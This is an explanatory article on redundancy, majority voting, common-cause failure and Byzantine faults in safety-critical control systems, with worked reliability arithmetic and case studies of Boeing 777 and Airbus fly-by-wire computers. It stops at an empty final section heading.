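# Redundancy, voting and common-mode failure in automated control systems

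## What is a redundant channel, and what does voting gain?

Redundancy in a control system means having more sensors, computers or actuators than the task needs, so that the system survives the loss of some. Engineers use it in airliner flight controls, in the systems that shut down nuclear reactors and chemical plants, and in spacecraft, where a wrong or missing command could kill people and nobody can stop to make repairs. They usually duplicate a whole channel, which is a complete path from sensor through computer to output that could do the job alone. A voter, which may be a circuit or software, compares the channels and chooses the value to use. Redundancy management is the wider logic that compares channels, declares one failed, removes it and reconfigures the rest.

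Such arrangements protect well against faults that affect one channel at a time, but poorly against a cause that all the channels share. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines redundancy as the presence of more than one *independent* means of accomplishing a function. Showing that channels are independent is much harder than counting them.

### Faults, errors and failures

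Computer engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, which ordinary speech mixes up. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of the error.

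Suppose a memory cell in a flight computer sticks at 1. The stuck cell is a fault, and it stays dormant as long as no program reads it. Once a program does, a wrong number enters the calculation, and that number is an error. If it reaches the elevator as a command, the channel has failed. Many errors never get that far. Redundancy adds one more barrier at the end of the chain, because the failure of a channel is only an error inside the larger system, and a voter can stop it there. (Aviation regulators use "error" in another sense, for a mistake by a pilot, a mechanic or a designer.)

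Faults like the stuck cell come from wear, heat, radiation or a flaw in one part. They occur at unpredictable times, so two copies of a computer seldom have the same one in the same hour. A design fault is a mistake in the specification, the circuit or the program. It is present in every copy from delivery and stays dormant until some input activates it. Since identical channels receive nearly identical inputs, it tends to become active in all of them together. Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a system does exactly what a wrong specification requires, which extra copies cannot prevent.

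### Standby spares and active channels

A system can keep a spare switched off until something breaks. One example, cited in a NASA design document, is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's self-test-and-repair computer. It had unpowered spares for its processors, memories and input-output units, and brought one into use when it found a permanent fault. This standby redundancy saves power, but it requires a mechanism to detect the fault and enough time to make the switch.

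A spare may also have failed before it is needed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) notes in its safety and security glossary that a failure in a backup may stay hidden until someone tests the backup or the main system needs it. The FAA calls this a latent failure. If a latent failure could combine with another failure to cause a hazardous or catastrophic condition, and designers cannot eliminate it, the FAA accepts a design in which the failure rate multiplied by the time the failure can stay hidden is no more than 1 in 1,000.

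In active redundancy, all the channels run continuously on the same inputs. With two channels, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which channel is at fault, so the system can only shut itself down or hand over to a human. With three, the voter takes the value on which two agree and treats the third channel as faulty. This relies on one channel failing alone being far more likely than two failing at once in the same way. If two channels do produce the same wrong value, the voter discards the correct one.

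After redundancy management removes one of three channels, the system can detect a disagreement between the remaining two but cannot determine by voting which is wrong. If the system must survive a second fault, designers therefore add a fourth channel or build checks into each channel to detect that channel's faults.

### Missed and spurious action

Protective systems, such as those that close a valve or shut down a reactor, can fail by missing a real demand or by acting when there is none. In *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, Lundteigen and Rausand list lost production, loss of confidence in the system, stress on equipment during shutdown and start-up, and the added risk of accidents during the restart among the harms of spurious action. Spurious action can also be dangerous in itself, as when an airbag goes off while the car is moving. The trigger may lie outside the equipment,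 as when a fire detector responds to reflected sunlight.

A *k*-out-of-*n* system acts when at least *k* of its *n* channels signal a demand. It still responds to a real demand when *n* − *k* channels cannot signal, and it does not act without one as long as no more than *k* − 1 channels signal falsely.

| Arrangement | Dead channels it tolerates | False calls it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| 1-out-of-2 | 1 | 0 |
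| 2-out-of-2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1-out-of-3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2-out-of-3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2-out-of-4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3-out-of-4 | 1 | 2 |

The two columns always add up to *n* − 1, so with a fixed number of channels a designer can only trade one protection for the other. A 2-out-of-3 system is the smallest arrangement that tolerates one fault of each kind, which explains much of its popularity. A 2-out-of-4 system becomes a 2-out-of-3 system when technicians take one channel out for testing, so it keeps both protections during the work.

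A 2-out-of-3 group can have far fewer spurious trips than a 1-out-of-3 group. If each channel raises a false call at rate λ, a 1-out-of-3 group trips at rate 3λ. A 2-out-of-3 group trips only if a second channel raises a false call before technicians have repaired the first, and Lundteigen and Rausand give a rate of about 6λ²τ for this, where τ is the mean repair time. With one false call per channel every ten years and repairs that take a day, the 1-out-of-3 group has three spurious trips a decade and the 2-out-of-3 group has one in roughly 6,000 years. The 6,000-year figure covers only independent false calls, so it should not be taken at face value. Lundteigen and Rausand add terms for false calls with a shared cause, and they keep only those terms in their summary formula for 2-out-of-3 groups.

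### The arithmetic of triplication

A protection system can put a reactor into a safe state, but an aircraft in flight has no such state, so its computers must keep producing correct commands. The voter therefore has to pass on a correct value, and the gain from voting is how much more often three channels produce a correct output than a single channel does.

The mathematician John von Neumann (1952) proposed feeding the same data into several identical machines and taking the majority result as true. He made the proposal in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures given at the California Institute of Technology and published in 1956. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, applied the idea to computers for space and military use, where maintenance during operation was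 impractical.

Let *R* be the probability that one channel works throughout the mission. The majority is right if all three channels work, which has probability *R*³, or if exactly two do. The failed channel can be any of the three, and each of those cases has probability *R*²(1 − *R*). Adding them gives

*R*(system) = *R*³ + 3*R*²(1 − *R*) = 3*R*² − 2*R*³

For *R* = 0.99, this is 3 × 0.9801 − 2 × 0.970299 = 0.999702. The chance of failure falls from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10,000. In almost all of the remaining failures, exactly two channels have failed. All three fail in only one mission in a million.

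| Reliability of one channel | Chance that one channel fails | Chance that the majority fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000003 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.028 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.648 |

If *q* is the chance that one channel fails, the majority fails with a probability of about 3*q*² when *q* is small. A channel ten times better therefore makes a trio a hundred times better. At the other end of the table triplication does harm. The difference between the trio and the single channel is

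3*R*² − 2*R*³ − *R* = *R*(1 − *R*)(2*R* − 1)

which is negative whenever *R* is below 0.5. When each channel is more likely than not to fail, a majority of them is likelier still. Lyons and Vanderkulk concluded that redundancy can greatly improve equipment that is already reliable and is of little use, or worse, for equipment that is not.

If channels fail at a constant rate, *R* drops below the same limit of 0.5 after about 0.7 of a channel's mean time to failure, and from then on a single channel would have been the better choice. On average, an unrepaired trio lasts only five-sixths as long as one channel. The trio is better only for missions that are short compared with the life of the parts, such as a flight of a few hours between inspections.

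### The perfect voter and the independent failure

The derivation rests on two assumptions: that the voter never fails, and that the channels fail independently.

Every output passes through the voter, and von Neumann noted that no system can be more reliable than its last component. If the voter in the example has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, the system's chance of failure rises from 3 to 13 in 10,000, most of it due to the voter. Lyons and Vanderkulk responded by triplicating the voters as well, and by dividing the computer into modules with a vote before each one. They considered a computer that had to run for its full mean time to failure, which a single copy would survive with probability 0.37. With voting circuits of reliability 0.999, splitting the machine into 67 triplicated modules raised that probability to 0.95. About 1,000 modules gave the best attainable result, 0.988. Beyond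 that number, the added voting circuits reduced reliability more than the finer division increased it.

Independence is the more troublesome assumption. It means that one channel's failure makes another's no more likely, and multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if it holds. Von Neumann assumed independence in his analysis to simplify it, but acknowledged that malfunctions that depend on each other are "a good deal more realistic".

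Even a little dependence between channels makes the trio fail much more often. Suppose one in ten of a channel's failures has a cause that also disables the other two (engineers call this share the beta factor). With *R* = 0.99, such joint failures occur once in 1,000 missions, over three times the failure rate given by the formula. For a design fault present in every channel, the share is 100%, and the trio fails exactly as often as a single channel.

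### Common causes and diversity

The IAEA defines a common-cause failure as the failure of two or more components or systems due to a single event or cause. The cause may be a design or manufacturing deficiency, a maintenance mistake, a natural event or a change in ambient conditions. The FAA adds local fires, leaking fluids, loss of a power supply and the failure of a sensor that feeds several systems. Chatri, Azhar and colleagues (2026) point out in *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* that these events are rare but can significantly affect the availability of a nuclear plant's safety systems.

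A common-mode failure is a common-cause failure in which the components fail in the same way. If water gets into an equipment bay, one computer may go silent while another outputs nonsense, and the disagreement is at least detectable. But if three copies of a program make the same mistake on the same input, their outputs agree, and the voter passes on the wrong value with no sign of a fault.

The usual remedy is diversity, which aviation calls dissimilarity. Designers deliberately make the channels different so that whatever causes one to fail is less likely to cause the others to fail. Channels can differ in manufacturer, working principle, physical method or design team. They can also differ in function, and the IAEA gives the example of a plant that shuts down on either a pressure limit or a temperature limit. Diversity makes a shared failure less likely, but how much less likely cannot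 be inferred merely from the channels looking different.

### One in a billion

Airliners depend heavily on the independence of their redundant channels. The FAA requires every catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, to be "extremely improbable", which it puts at an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less.

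The one-in-a-billion figure comes from the Concorde programme of the 1960s. British regulators reckoned that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, so they wanted fewer than one system-caused accident in ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which gave one in a billion hours. The figure rests on three round guesses, and it applies to each failure condition separately, not to the aircraft as a whole. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982. In *System Safety Assessments* (2024), it revised the underlying rule but kept the figure because it judged the safety achieved in service acceptable.

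A single channel cannot meet this standard, because the rule allows no single failure to be catastrophic, however improbable it is. A channel that failed once in 100,000 hours would also miss the target of one failure in a billion hours (about 114,000 years) by a factor of 10,000. Three such channels, all working at take-off and failing independently, would lose their majority at a rate of about 3 in ten billion per hour on a one-hour flight. On a ten-hour flight the average rate rises to 3 in a billion per hour, about the highest the FAA will accept as "on the order of" its target.

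Those figures come from multiplying small probabilities, which assumes that the channels fail independently. To keep joint failures of the same three channels at one in a billion per hour, no more than one in 10,000 of a channel's failures can come from a cause that also disables the others. The FAA cautions that "such independence may not exist in the practical sense" and calls for specific studies of it. It also counts any set of failures as a single failure unless they can be shown to be independent, which puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. The loss of three identical computers therefore counts as one failure if they have a common weakness that nobody has examined.

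## How do fly-by-wire computers vote?

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which calculate how far the rudder, elevators and other control surfaces should move and command the actuators that move them. Older airliners connected the controls to the actuators with rods, cables and pulleys.

Briere, Favre and Traverse (2001), in *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft*, give two requirements for a fly-by-wire system. It must not send erroneous signals, and its complete loss must be extremely improbable. An erroneous signal can drive an elevator to the end of its travel, which engineers call a runaway. A computer that stops sending signals does less harm, as long as another can take over.

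### One control cycle

*Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001) describes how a command travels through the flight controls of Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner. When the pilot pulls the control column, transducers turn its movement into electrical signals. Four units called Actuator Control Electronics (ACEs) digitize the signals and transmit them over three data buses. Three primary flight computers read the buses, which also carry airspeed, attitude and other measurements. For each critical quantity, every computer receives several redundant readings and selects one value.

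Each computer then calculates a command for every surface. The computers exchange their commands, and each one sends the middle of the three values to the ACEs. The ACEs convert the commands into analogue signals for the actuators. Sensors send the position of each surface back to the computers, and the cycle repeats.

The 777 votes on the sensor readings and again on the commands, for much the same reason that Lyons and Vanderkulk put a vote before each module. If each computer relied on its own sensor, a broken sensor in one channel and a broken computer in another would leave only one of the three channels correct. Voting on the readings first gives all three computers a good value, so the two working computers can outvote the broken one.

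### Why healthy channels disagree

Two copies of a program give the same answer if they receive exactly the same inputs, but flight computers often receive different ones. Briere and colleagues list sensor inaccuracy, tolerances in the mechanical installation and computers running out of step as causes. If an aircraft is rolling at 20 degrees per second and two computers read the bank angle a hundredth of a second apart, their readings differ by 0.2 degrees even with perfect sensors. Such differences can grow because many control laws (the formulas that turn the pilot's inputs and the aircraft's motion into commands) keep a running sum of past errors.

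The actuators on a single control surface can differ too. On the 777, two actuators drive each elevator and three drive the rudder, all at full power. If one tries to hold the surface in a slightly different position from its neighbour, the two push against each other and twist the surface. To correct this, according to Bartley, each actuator has a pressure sensor, and the flight computers adjust the individual commands until the pressures match.

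### Mid-value selection

Mid-value selection puts three sensor readings in order and uses the middle one. If the airspeed sensors read 250, 252 and 90 knots, the voter uses 250. The mean would be 197, which is more than 50 knots too low. A voter that accepted only equal readings would often reject all three, because working sensors rarely agree exactly.

| Three readings (knots) | Mean | Middle value |
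|---|---|---|
| 250, 251, 252 | 251 | 251 |
| 250, 252, 90 | 197 | 250 |
| 250, 252, 400 | 301 | 252 |
| 250, 90, 91 | 144 | 91 |

When one of three sensors is faulty, the middle value always stays within the range of the two good readings, however large the error. A faulty reading outside that range is never the middle value, and one inside it does no harm. The method works from the first instant of the fault, before any logic has identified the faulty sensor. It also makes the later removal of that sensor smooth. If the sensors read 90, 250 and 252 knots, removing the 90-knot reading makes the output of a system that averages its inputs jump from 197 to 251 knots. The output of a system that used the middle value and now averages the remaining two moves from 250 to 251.

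The last row of the table shows that when two sensors have the same fault, the middle value is close to their wrong readings and the good sensor is outvoted.

The 777's computers apply mid-value selection to the readings from three radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. Bartley's example of a dangerous fault is an altimeter that reads 500 feet when the aircraft is at 200. The computers also apply mid-value selection to their commands, so all three send identical values to the ACEs if each has received the same three commands. A faulty unit that sends different values to different computers breaks this condition.

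### Thresholds, persistence and latching

Mid-value selection keeps a wrong reading out of the calculation but leaves the faulty sensor connected, so a second fault could leave two wrong readings and only one good one. Redundancy management therefore has to remove the faulty sensor. It does this when the sensor's reading differs from the others by more than a set threshold for at least a set persistence time.

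Suppose the threshold is 10 knots and the persistence time is one second. The computers reject the sensor reading 90 knots after one second. They correctly keep a sensor that a gust pushes 15 knots too high for a third of a second. But they also keep a sensor with a constant error of 8 knots, as long as the other sensors remain accurate.

Briere and colleagues write that these settings must be "wide" enough to avoid unwanted disconnections and "tight" enough that the aircraft can tolerate any undetected failure. Airbus's designers add up the normal tolerances to find how wide a setting has to be. They then assess how the largest undetectable error would affect the aircraft's handling and structural loads.

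Designers can get the normal tolerances wrong. On several early flights of the 777, the computers shut off all control of a working rudder because its sensors reported that it had moved about 2 degrees further than commanded. According to The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995), the programmers had not anticipated how much the tail would flex when the rudder moved, and they solved the problem by widening the acceptable range. DO-178B, the aviation industry's guideline for airborne software, describes the same risk for software versions that check each other. It states that the chance of losing a function rises if transients exceed the comparator's threshold, in a passage reproduced in the National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997).

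Frequent alarms cost money even when they endanger nobody. Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris (2006) explain in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* that Airbus prefers continuous monitoring in flight to periodic tests on the ground, because aircraft then depart with fewer hidden failures. They concede that a monitor that is too "talkative" burdens the airline, and that adjusting all the detection mechanisms has been difficult.

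Once redundancy management has removed a unit, it can latch the decision, so that the unit stays out even if its readings return to normal. Latching prevents a loose connection from switching a sensor in and out many times a minute, but it also means that a brief disturbance can remove a healthy unit for the rest of the flight. *Airborne Advanced Reconfigurable Computer System (ARCS)*, a design study for a new transport aircraft, instead describes a triple computer that drops automatically from three units to two and then to one, but recovers the lost redundancy if the fault proves to be transient.

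### When three become two

Flight computers cannot select a middle value when only two readings remain. If the two remaining radio altimeters on the 777 disagree by more than a preset amount, the computers discard both, and the functions that need radio altitude must operate without it. Similarly, the Space Shuttle's computer design had to cover every failure in flight-critical functions only while more than two redundant computers were operating (Sklaroff, *Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers*, 1976).

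When only one sensor still measures a quantity, computers can sometimes check it against different sensors using a physical equation, a method called analytical redundancy. Airbus aircraft carry three units that measure air data and motion. If only one of them can still supply the pitch rate, the computers use that rate to estimate the load factor, which is the acceleration that the occupants feel as weight, and compare the estimate with readings from separate accelerometers. In a steady pull-up, the extra acceleration equals the aircraft's speed multiplied by its pitch rate. At 200 metres per second and one degree per second, the increase is about 3.5 metres per second squared, or 0.36 g. If the accelerometers don't show this increase, the pitch rate or the accelerometer readings are wrong. The check is partial because it covers only the quantities in the equation.

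### The Boeing 777

*Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* (Yeh, 1998) describes the central feature of the 777's design as triple redundancy in all hardware: computers, electrical power, hydraulic power and communication paths. Each of the three primary flight computers is a channel with three lanes, making nine lanes in total. Each lane has its own microprocessor, power supply and bus interface.

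The three lanes in a computer calculate the same control laws at the same time, but only one, the master, transmits. If one lane's output differs from that of the other two, those two flag it as failed. According to FlightGlobal, the computer continues on two lanes and shuts down if another fails. Most faults should therefore be contained in the computer where they began, without the other two computers having to outvote it.

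Some of this redundancy lets the airline wait for a convenient time to make repairs. The 777 may keep flying for ten days with two failed lanes, if they are in different computers, and for one day with an entire computer out of action.

The nine lanes that Bartley calls identical do the same calculations, but they don't all use the same processor. Each flight computer contains three different microprocessors, and each type needs its own compiler, the program that translates source code into the processor's instructions. If one compiler mistranslates an instruction, the error appears in one lane of every flight computer, where the other two lanes outvote it. A mistake in the source code, however, reaches all nine lanes.

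Boeing originally meant to protect against mistakes in the source code as well. It assigned three teams at the supplier, GEC-Avionics, to write separate programs, a method called N-version programming. Pilgrim, an engineer there, recalled in a newsgroup post that the three languages were to be C, Ada and PLM. The Seattle Times, citing a source close to the company, reported that the teams kept asking Boeing to clarify its specification. This slowed the work until Boeing chose to have one team write a single program for all the lanes. Clarifications also make the programs less diverse if every team receives the same answer.

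Yeh gives a more technical case for the single program. University experiments had shown that separately written programs can contain similar errors, and in Boeing's experience errors came most often from the requirements. Three teams that faithfully implement a wrong requirement produce three programs with the same fault. A book reviewer critical of the newspaper's coverage adds, on the University of Bielefeld's website, that Boeing decided after extended study and that the change raised short-term costs. The accounts are compatible, since teams are likely to misread a specification that needs constant clarification.

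Yeh's argument shows that three separate programs would have protected the aircraft less than their number suggests, but they could still have caught an ordinary slip by one programmer. Boeing gave up that protection and relied on getting one program right.

The 777 can also fly without that program. In normal mode, the flight computers provide every function, including protections that discourage the pilot from stalling or banking too steeply. If the aircraft loses all its air data, for example, the computers change to a secondary mode without these protections. In direct mode, the ACEs ignore the flight computers and move the surfaces according to the positions of the pilot's controls. Direct mode starts automatically if all three flight computers fail, and the pilot can also select it with a switch. The pilot may need the switch if the shared program contains a mistake, because the voting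 logic cannot detect it. Mechanical cables also run to two spoiler panels on the wings and to the horizontal stabiliser.

### The Airbus A320 to A340

In Airbus's design, only one computer at a time controls a given function, and the others stand by with their power on. The system therefore does not take the middle of several computers' commands. Each computer has a command side and a monitor side, with separate processors, memories, power supplies and software. Both sides calculate what the control surface should do, and the monitor also compares the surface's actual position with its own calculation. If the two sides differ by more than a threshold for longer than a confirmation time, relays cut the computer's outputs.

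Each computer continuously transmits a signal that it is healthy. When a computer loses control of a function, its signal stops and the computer with the next highest priority takes over, with little or no jerk at the control surface. Traverse and colleagues describe the sequence for pitch control on the A340-600. The first primary computer, PRIM1, normally moves both elevators through actuators on the green hydraulic circuit. If PRIM1 or one of its actuators fails, PRIM2 takes over, using the blue circuit on the left and the yellow on the right. SEC1, a secondary computer, is next in line, followed by another secondary. Any one of these four computers can control the aircraft. Three would meet the safety objectives, but Airbus added the fourth so that the aircraft can take off with one failed.

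The A320 has two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) and three spoiler and elevator computers (SECs). Thomson-CSF built the ELACs around a Motorola 68010 processor, while SFENA and Aerospatiale built the SECs around an Intel 80186. The two types also have different functional specifications. Each type has separate software for its command and monitor sides, so the aircraft carries four software packages, although one would be enough functionally.

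The difference between command and monitor software guards against a runaway, and the difference between ELAC and SEC guards against the loss of every computer. Suppose the ELAC's command software contains a mistake that would move an elevator the wrong way. The monitor software is different, so it probably does not contain the same mistake, and the first ELAC shuts itself off. The second ELAC runs the same command software on nearly the same inputs, so it may shut itself off too. Control then passes to a SEC, which has different software and a different processor.

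Two in-service incidents support using different types of computer. After an air-conditioning failure on an A320, the temperature rose and both ELACs stopped working, because a batch of them contained a component whose temperature range did not quite match the specification. On an A340, a peculiar hardware failure in a single component temporarily disabled the logic of all three primary computers. Neither event involved software. The secondary computers remained available both times, while extra computers of the same type as those that failed might well have failed too. Traverse and colleagues consider that these two cases fully justify having two types.

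Keeping the computer types different has become harder because the number of electronics suppliers is falling. Two design teams that choose their parts independently are increasingly likely to choose some of the same ones, so Airbus has the teams meet and agree to use different components.

Airbus aircraft also change to simpler control laws as they lose sensors. The normal laws need agreement between at least two independent sources. With all three air data and motion units working, the computers keep the aircraft within safe limits of speed, load and angle. With one unit left, the pilot gets warnings instead of those limits. With none, the computers use direct law, in which each surface moves in proportion to the stick. On the A320, the elaborate laws run only in the ELACs. The SECs contain only the direct laws, and Traverse and colleagues consider their software more robust because it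 is simpler.

Airbus provides a back-up below direct law that is separate from the main computers. It was mechanical on the A320 and became electrical on the A380. Traverse (2004) notes that Airbus takes no credit for this back-up in certification, so the computers have to meet the safety target without it.

### Masking a fault or shutting off

The two designs expose the aircraft to a fault for different lengths of time. When three computers compare commands and use the middle one, a single wrong command never reaches the actuator. The persistence time affects only how soon redundancy management removes the faulty computer. In a command and monitor pair, the wrong command moves the surface until the monitor confirms the disagreement. If a surface runs away at 30 degrees per second and confirmation takes a tenth of a second, the surface moves 3 degrees before the computer stops driving it.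 For the elevators, Airbus shortened this interval by placing sensors on the valves that drive the actuators, where a fault shows up before the surface moves far.

Voting also needs less hardware than self-checking pairs. Three voting computers can keep working after one fault, while self-checking designs need two pairs, or four computers, to do the same, because a fault in one computer also takes its healthy partner out of service.

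In return, the pair handles a failure simply, because it does not have to establish which half is wrong and no other computer has to agree that it should stop. Its weak point is a latent failure of the monitor, which leaves nothing to stop a faulty command side. Airbus computers therefore test themselves whenever the aircraft is powered up, which happens at least once a day. With a daily test, the FAA's present limit for latent failures would allow a monitor to fail silently about once in 24,000 hours.

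The 777's flight computers combine the two approaches. They outvote one another while they have enough working lanes and shut themselves down when they do not. In a later patent application, *Method and apparatus for obtaining high integrity and availability in multi-channel systems*, Yeh (2005) moved closer to the Airbus arrangement. He kept three flight computers but gave each only two lanes, with different processors and compilers, and described the result as "fail-passive to generic errors", meaning that such errors produce no output instead of a wrong one. If all three computers contain the same two processor types, a design error in one type makes the lanes disagree in every computer. Each computer must then stop, because it has no third lane to outvote the error, and the aircraft needs a simpler path from the pilot's controls to the actuators.

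## What if a faulty unit tells different computers different things?

A majority vote among three computers depends on all of them counting the same votes. Suppose two healthy flight computers must decide whether the aircraft is below 200 feet. Their altimeters read 199 and 201 feet, so the first computer votes yes and the second votes no. A faulty third computer sends "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. The first then counts two votes for yes, the second counts two for no, and the two healthy computers run different control laws.

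In *Murphy Was an Optimist*, a collection of improbable failures, Honeywell engineer Driscoll defines a Byzantine fault as any fault that presents different symptoms to different observers. Mid-value selection limits the damage when computers vote on a quantity such as an elevator angle, but a yes-or-no decision has no middle value to select.

### The generals' problem

According to SRI's *Software implemented fault tolerance*, NASA asked the research institute in 1973 to build an experimental computer that could control an aircraft's safety-critical functions. Researchers on this project, called SIFT, formulated the problem of a faulty unit telling different computers different things. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) showed what it takes to solve it in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*. Lamport recalls that until then people generally assumed a three-processor system could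 tolerate one faulty processor.

The Draper Laboratory, which designed fault-tolerant computers for spacecraft and submarines, had come close to the same result. Its engineers had seen clocks fail this way and concluded in 1973 that a simple majority of good clocks was not enough. Lala and Harper, in *Architectural Principles for Safety-Critical Real-Time Applications*, admit that the laboratory did not realise data messages could fail the same way.

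Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, retold the problem as a story, which Lamport thought the best way to attract attention to it. Generals camped around an enemy city must agree on whether to attack or retreat. They can communicate only by messenger, and some of them may be traitors. The problem reduces to a commander sending an order to his lieutenants under two conditions:

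1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sends.

In a control system, the commander is the unit, such as a sensor, that supplies a value, and the lieutenants are the computers that use it. A traitor is a faulty unit. All healthy computers must therefore use the same value, and if the source is healthy, that value must be the one the source sent.

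### Why three units are too few

Suppose a sensor unit S sends a 0 or a 1 to each of two computers, A and B, and the computers then report to each other what they received. At most one of the three is faulty.

Suppose first that B is faulty. S sends 1 to both computers, but B reports to A that it received 0. A now has a 1 from S and a 0 from B. Since S is healthy, the second condition requires A to use 1.

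Now suppose that S is faulty and sends 1 to A and 0 to B. B correctly reports its 0 to A. A holds the same messages as before, so it must again use 1. By the same reasoning, B must use 0, because it holds a 0 from S and a 1 from A. The two healthy computers end up with different values, which breaks the first condition.

More rounds of messages don't help, because a faulty B can keep sending whatever a healthy B would have sent in the other case. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be "very suspicious" of informal arguments like this one, because they have seen equally plausible proofs of false results, and they refer to the 1980 paper for a rigorous proof.

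When a value comes from a single source, a wider tolerance doesn't make three units enough either. Suppose three generals could guarantee that the lieutenants attack within ten minutes of each other. The commander could then use 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat", and the lieutenants could recover a yes-or-no order from the approximate times. Since three generals cannot solve the yes-or-no problem, they cannot solve the approximate one.

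### How four units agree

With a third computer, C, the following procedure tolerates one fault:

1. S sends its value to A, B and C.
2. Each computer forwards the value it received to the other two.
3. Each computer takes the majority of the three values it now holds, counting a missing message as 0.

In the table's first case, S sends 1 to A, B and C, and a faulty C forwards 0 to A and 1 to B. In the second, S is faulty and sends 1 to A, 0 to B and 1 to C.

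| Faulty unit | Computer | Value via A | Value via B | Value via C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S | A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| S | B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| S | C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When C is faulty, A and B each hold two correct values, which outvote anything C sends. When S is faulty, all three computers are healthy and forward their values correctly, so they hold the same list and get the same result when they apply the same rule to it.

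The computers may still agree on a false reading, as they did in the second case if the true value was 0. Getting a correct value also requires several sensors. In the design that Lala and Harper describe, three sensors each connect to a different channel, and the channels run the exchange once for each sensor. Every channel then holds the same three readings and applies mid-value selection to them.

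### The general results

Tolerating *m* Byzantine faults takes at least 3*m* + 1 units. If 3*m* units were enough, each of three units could simulate *m* of them. One faulty unit would then corrupt at most *m* of the simulated ones, so three units could tolerate one fault, which is impossible.

The units also need *m* + 1 rounds of exchange, which Fischer and Lynch proved is the minimum for any solution. Two units that can reach each other only through intermediaries need 2*m* + 1 independent paths between them, so that most of the paths are always free of faulty units.

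| Faults tolerated | Units | Rounds | Independent paths | Messages to distribute one value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 156 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 7 | 3,609 |

The last column counts every message in the basic algorithm. Designers can combine messages to reduce the number, but Lamport and colleagues expected it to remain large.

The units' clocks must also agree to within a known limit, because a computer can detect a missing message only by waiting for a fixed time. Keeping the clocks in agreement when some units are faulty is as hard as the original problem.

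Signed messages reduce the number of units needed for agreement. The three-unit system fails because B can misreport what S sent. If S signs each value with a code that no other unit can generate, a faulty B cannot forge a 0 from S. If S is faulty and sends a signed 1 to A and a signed 0 to B, the two computers exchange these values and both see that S signed conflicting ones. They can then identify S as faulty and use the same default. With signatures, agreement is possible however many units are faulty, although it still takes *m* + 1 rounds. Computers that also vote on their outputs need a healthy majority, which requires 2*m* + 1 computers, or three for one fault.

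In his note on the 1980 paper, Lamport complains that most designers reject this method because they associate it with expensive cryptography. A signature that only has to resist random faults can be very simple. One example in the 1982 paper multiplies the message by a secret odd number and keeps the last binary digits of the result. If it keeps 32 digits, a faulty unit without the secret number has about one chance in four billion of producing the right signature.

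Driscoll and colleagues disagree, stating in *The real Byzantine Generals* (2004) that cryptography is not a useful solution in actual systems. Lamport's argument covers a unit that sends a wrong but definite value, whereas electrical faults can produce an indefinite one.

### Half a bit

Computers connected to the same wire can read different values from it. A digital receiver reads a voltage above one limit as 1 and a voltage below a lower limit as 0. Between the limits, the reading depends on the receiver. If a damaged transmitter puts out 1.4 volts, a receiver that switches at 1.3 volts reads 1 and one that switches at 1.5 volts reads 0. Driscoll calls such a signal "½". He lists manufacturing tolerance, temperature, supply voltage and fields from nearby wires among the things that shift a receiver's switching point.

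Designers usually add a checksum, a few extra bits calculated from the message, so that receivers can detect corruption, but it may not catch this fault. The simplest checksum is a parity bit, which makes the number of 1s even. Suppose the message is 1, 1, ½, where ½ is a marginal signal that receivers can read as 1 or 0. If the transmitter calculates the parity bit from that signal, the parity bit can also come out as ½. One receiver may then read 1, 1, 1 with parity 1, while the other reads 1, 1, 0 with parity 0. Both checks pass, so the receivers accept different messages. A signature calculated from a marginal bit can have the same weakness.

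A faulty unit can also send a message at a marginal time, so that some computers accept it and others reject it. NASA's *System Agreement Failures* describes an experiment in which researchers exposed a controller chip to heavy ions. The chip was for TTP/C, a data bus developed for cars and later used in aircraft. The radiation corrupted the chip's timing registers, so it transmitted slightly too early or too late. When a message was early, receiving chips with slightly fast clocks accepted it, while those with slower clocks rejected it.

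TTP/C stops units from communicating if they disagree about whether a transmission was valid, so the network split into two groups. Its designers had planned for this by making units in the smaller group stop transmitting. In several runs, however, the faulty chip kept transmitting and split the remaining units again, until the whole system failed. The bus's clock synchronisation method could tolerate such a fault, but it depended on the logic that had split the network. Later chips have parity checks and other protection against corrupted registers.

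Computers can disagree about which sensor to trust even when all the sensors and computers are healthy. Suppose three airspeed sensors read 241, about 250 and 259 knots, and each computer blocks any sensor more than 10 knots from the middle value. The middle reading fluctuates, and the computers sample it at different times. A computer that samples it at 252 blocks the lowest sensor, and one that samples it at 248 blocks the highest. NASA points out that this disagreement can persist, and that the computers may later select quite different values as the airspeed changes.

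### Byzantine faults in service

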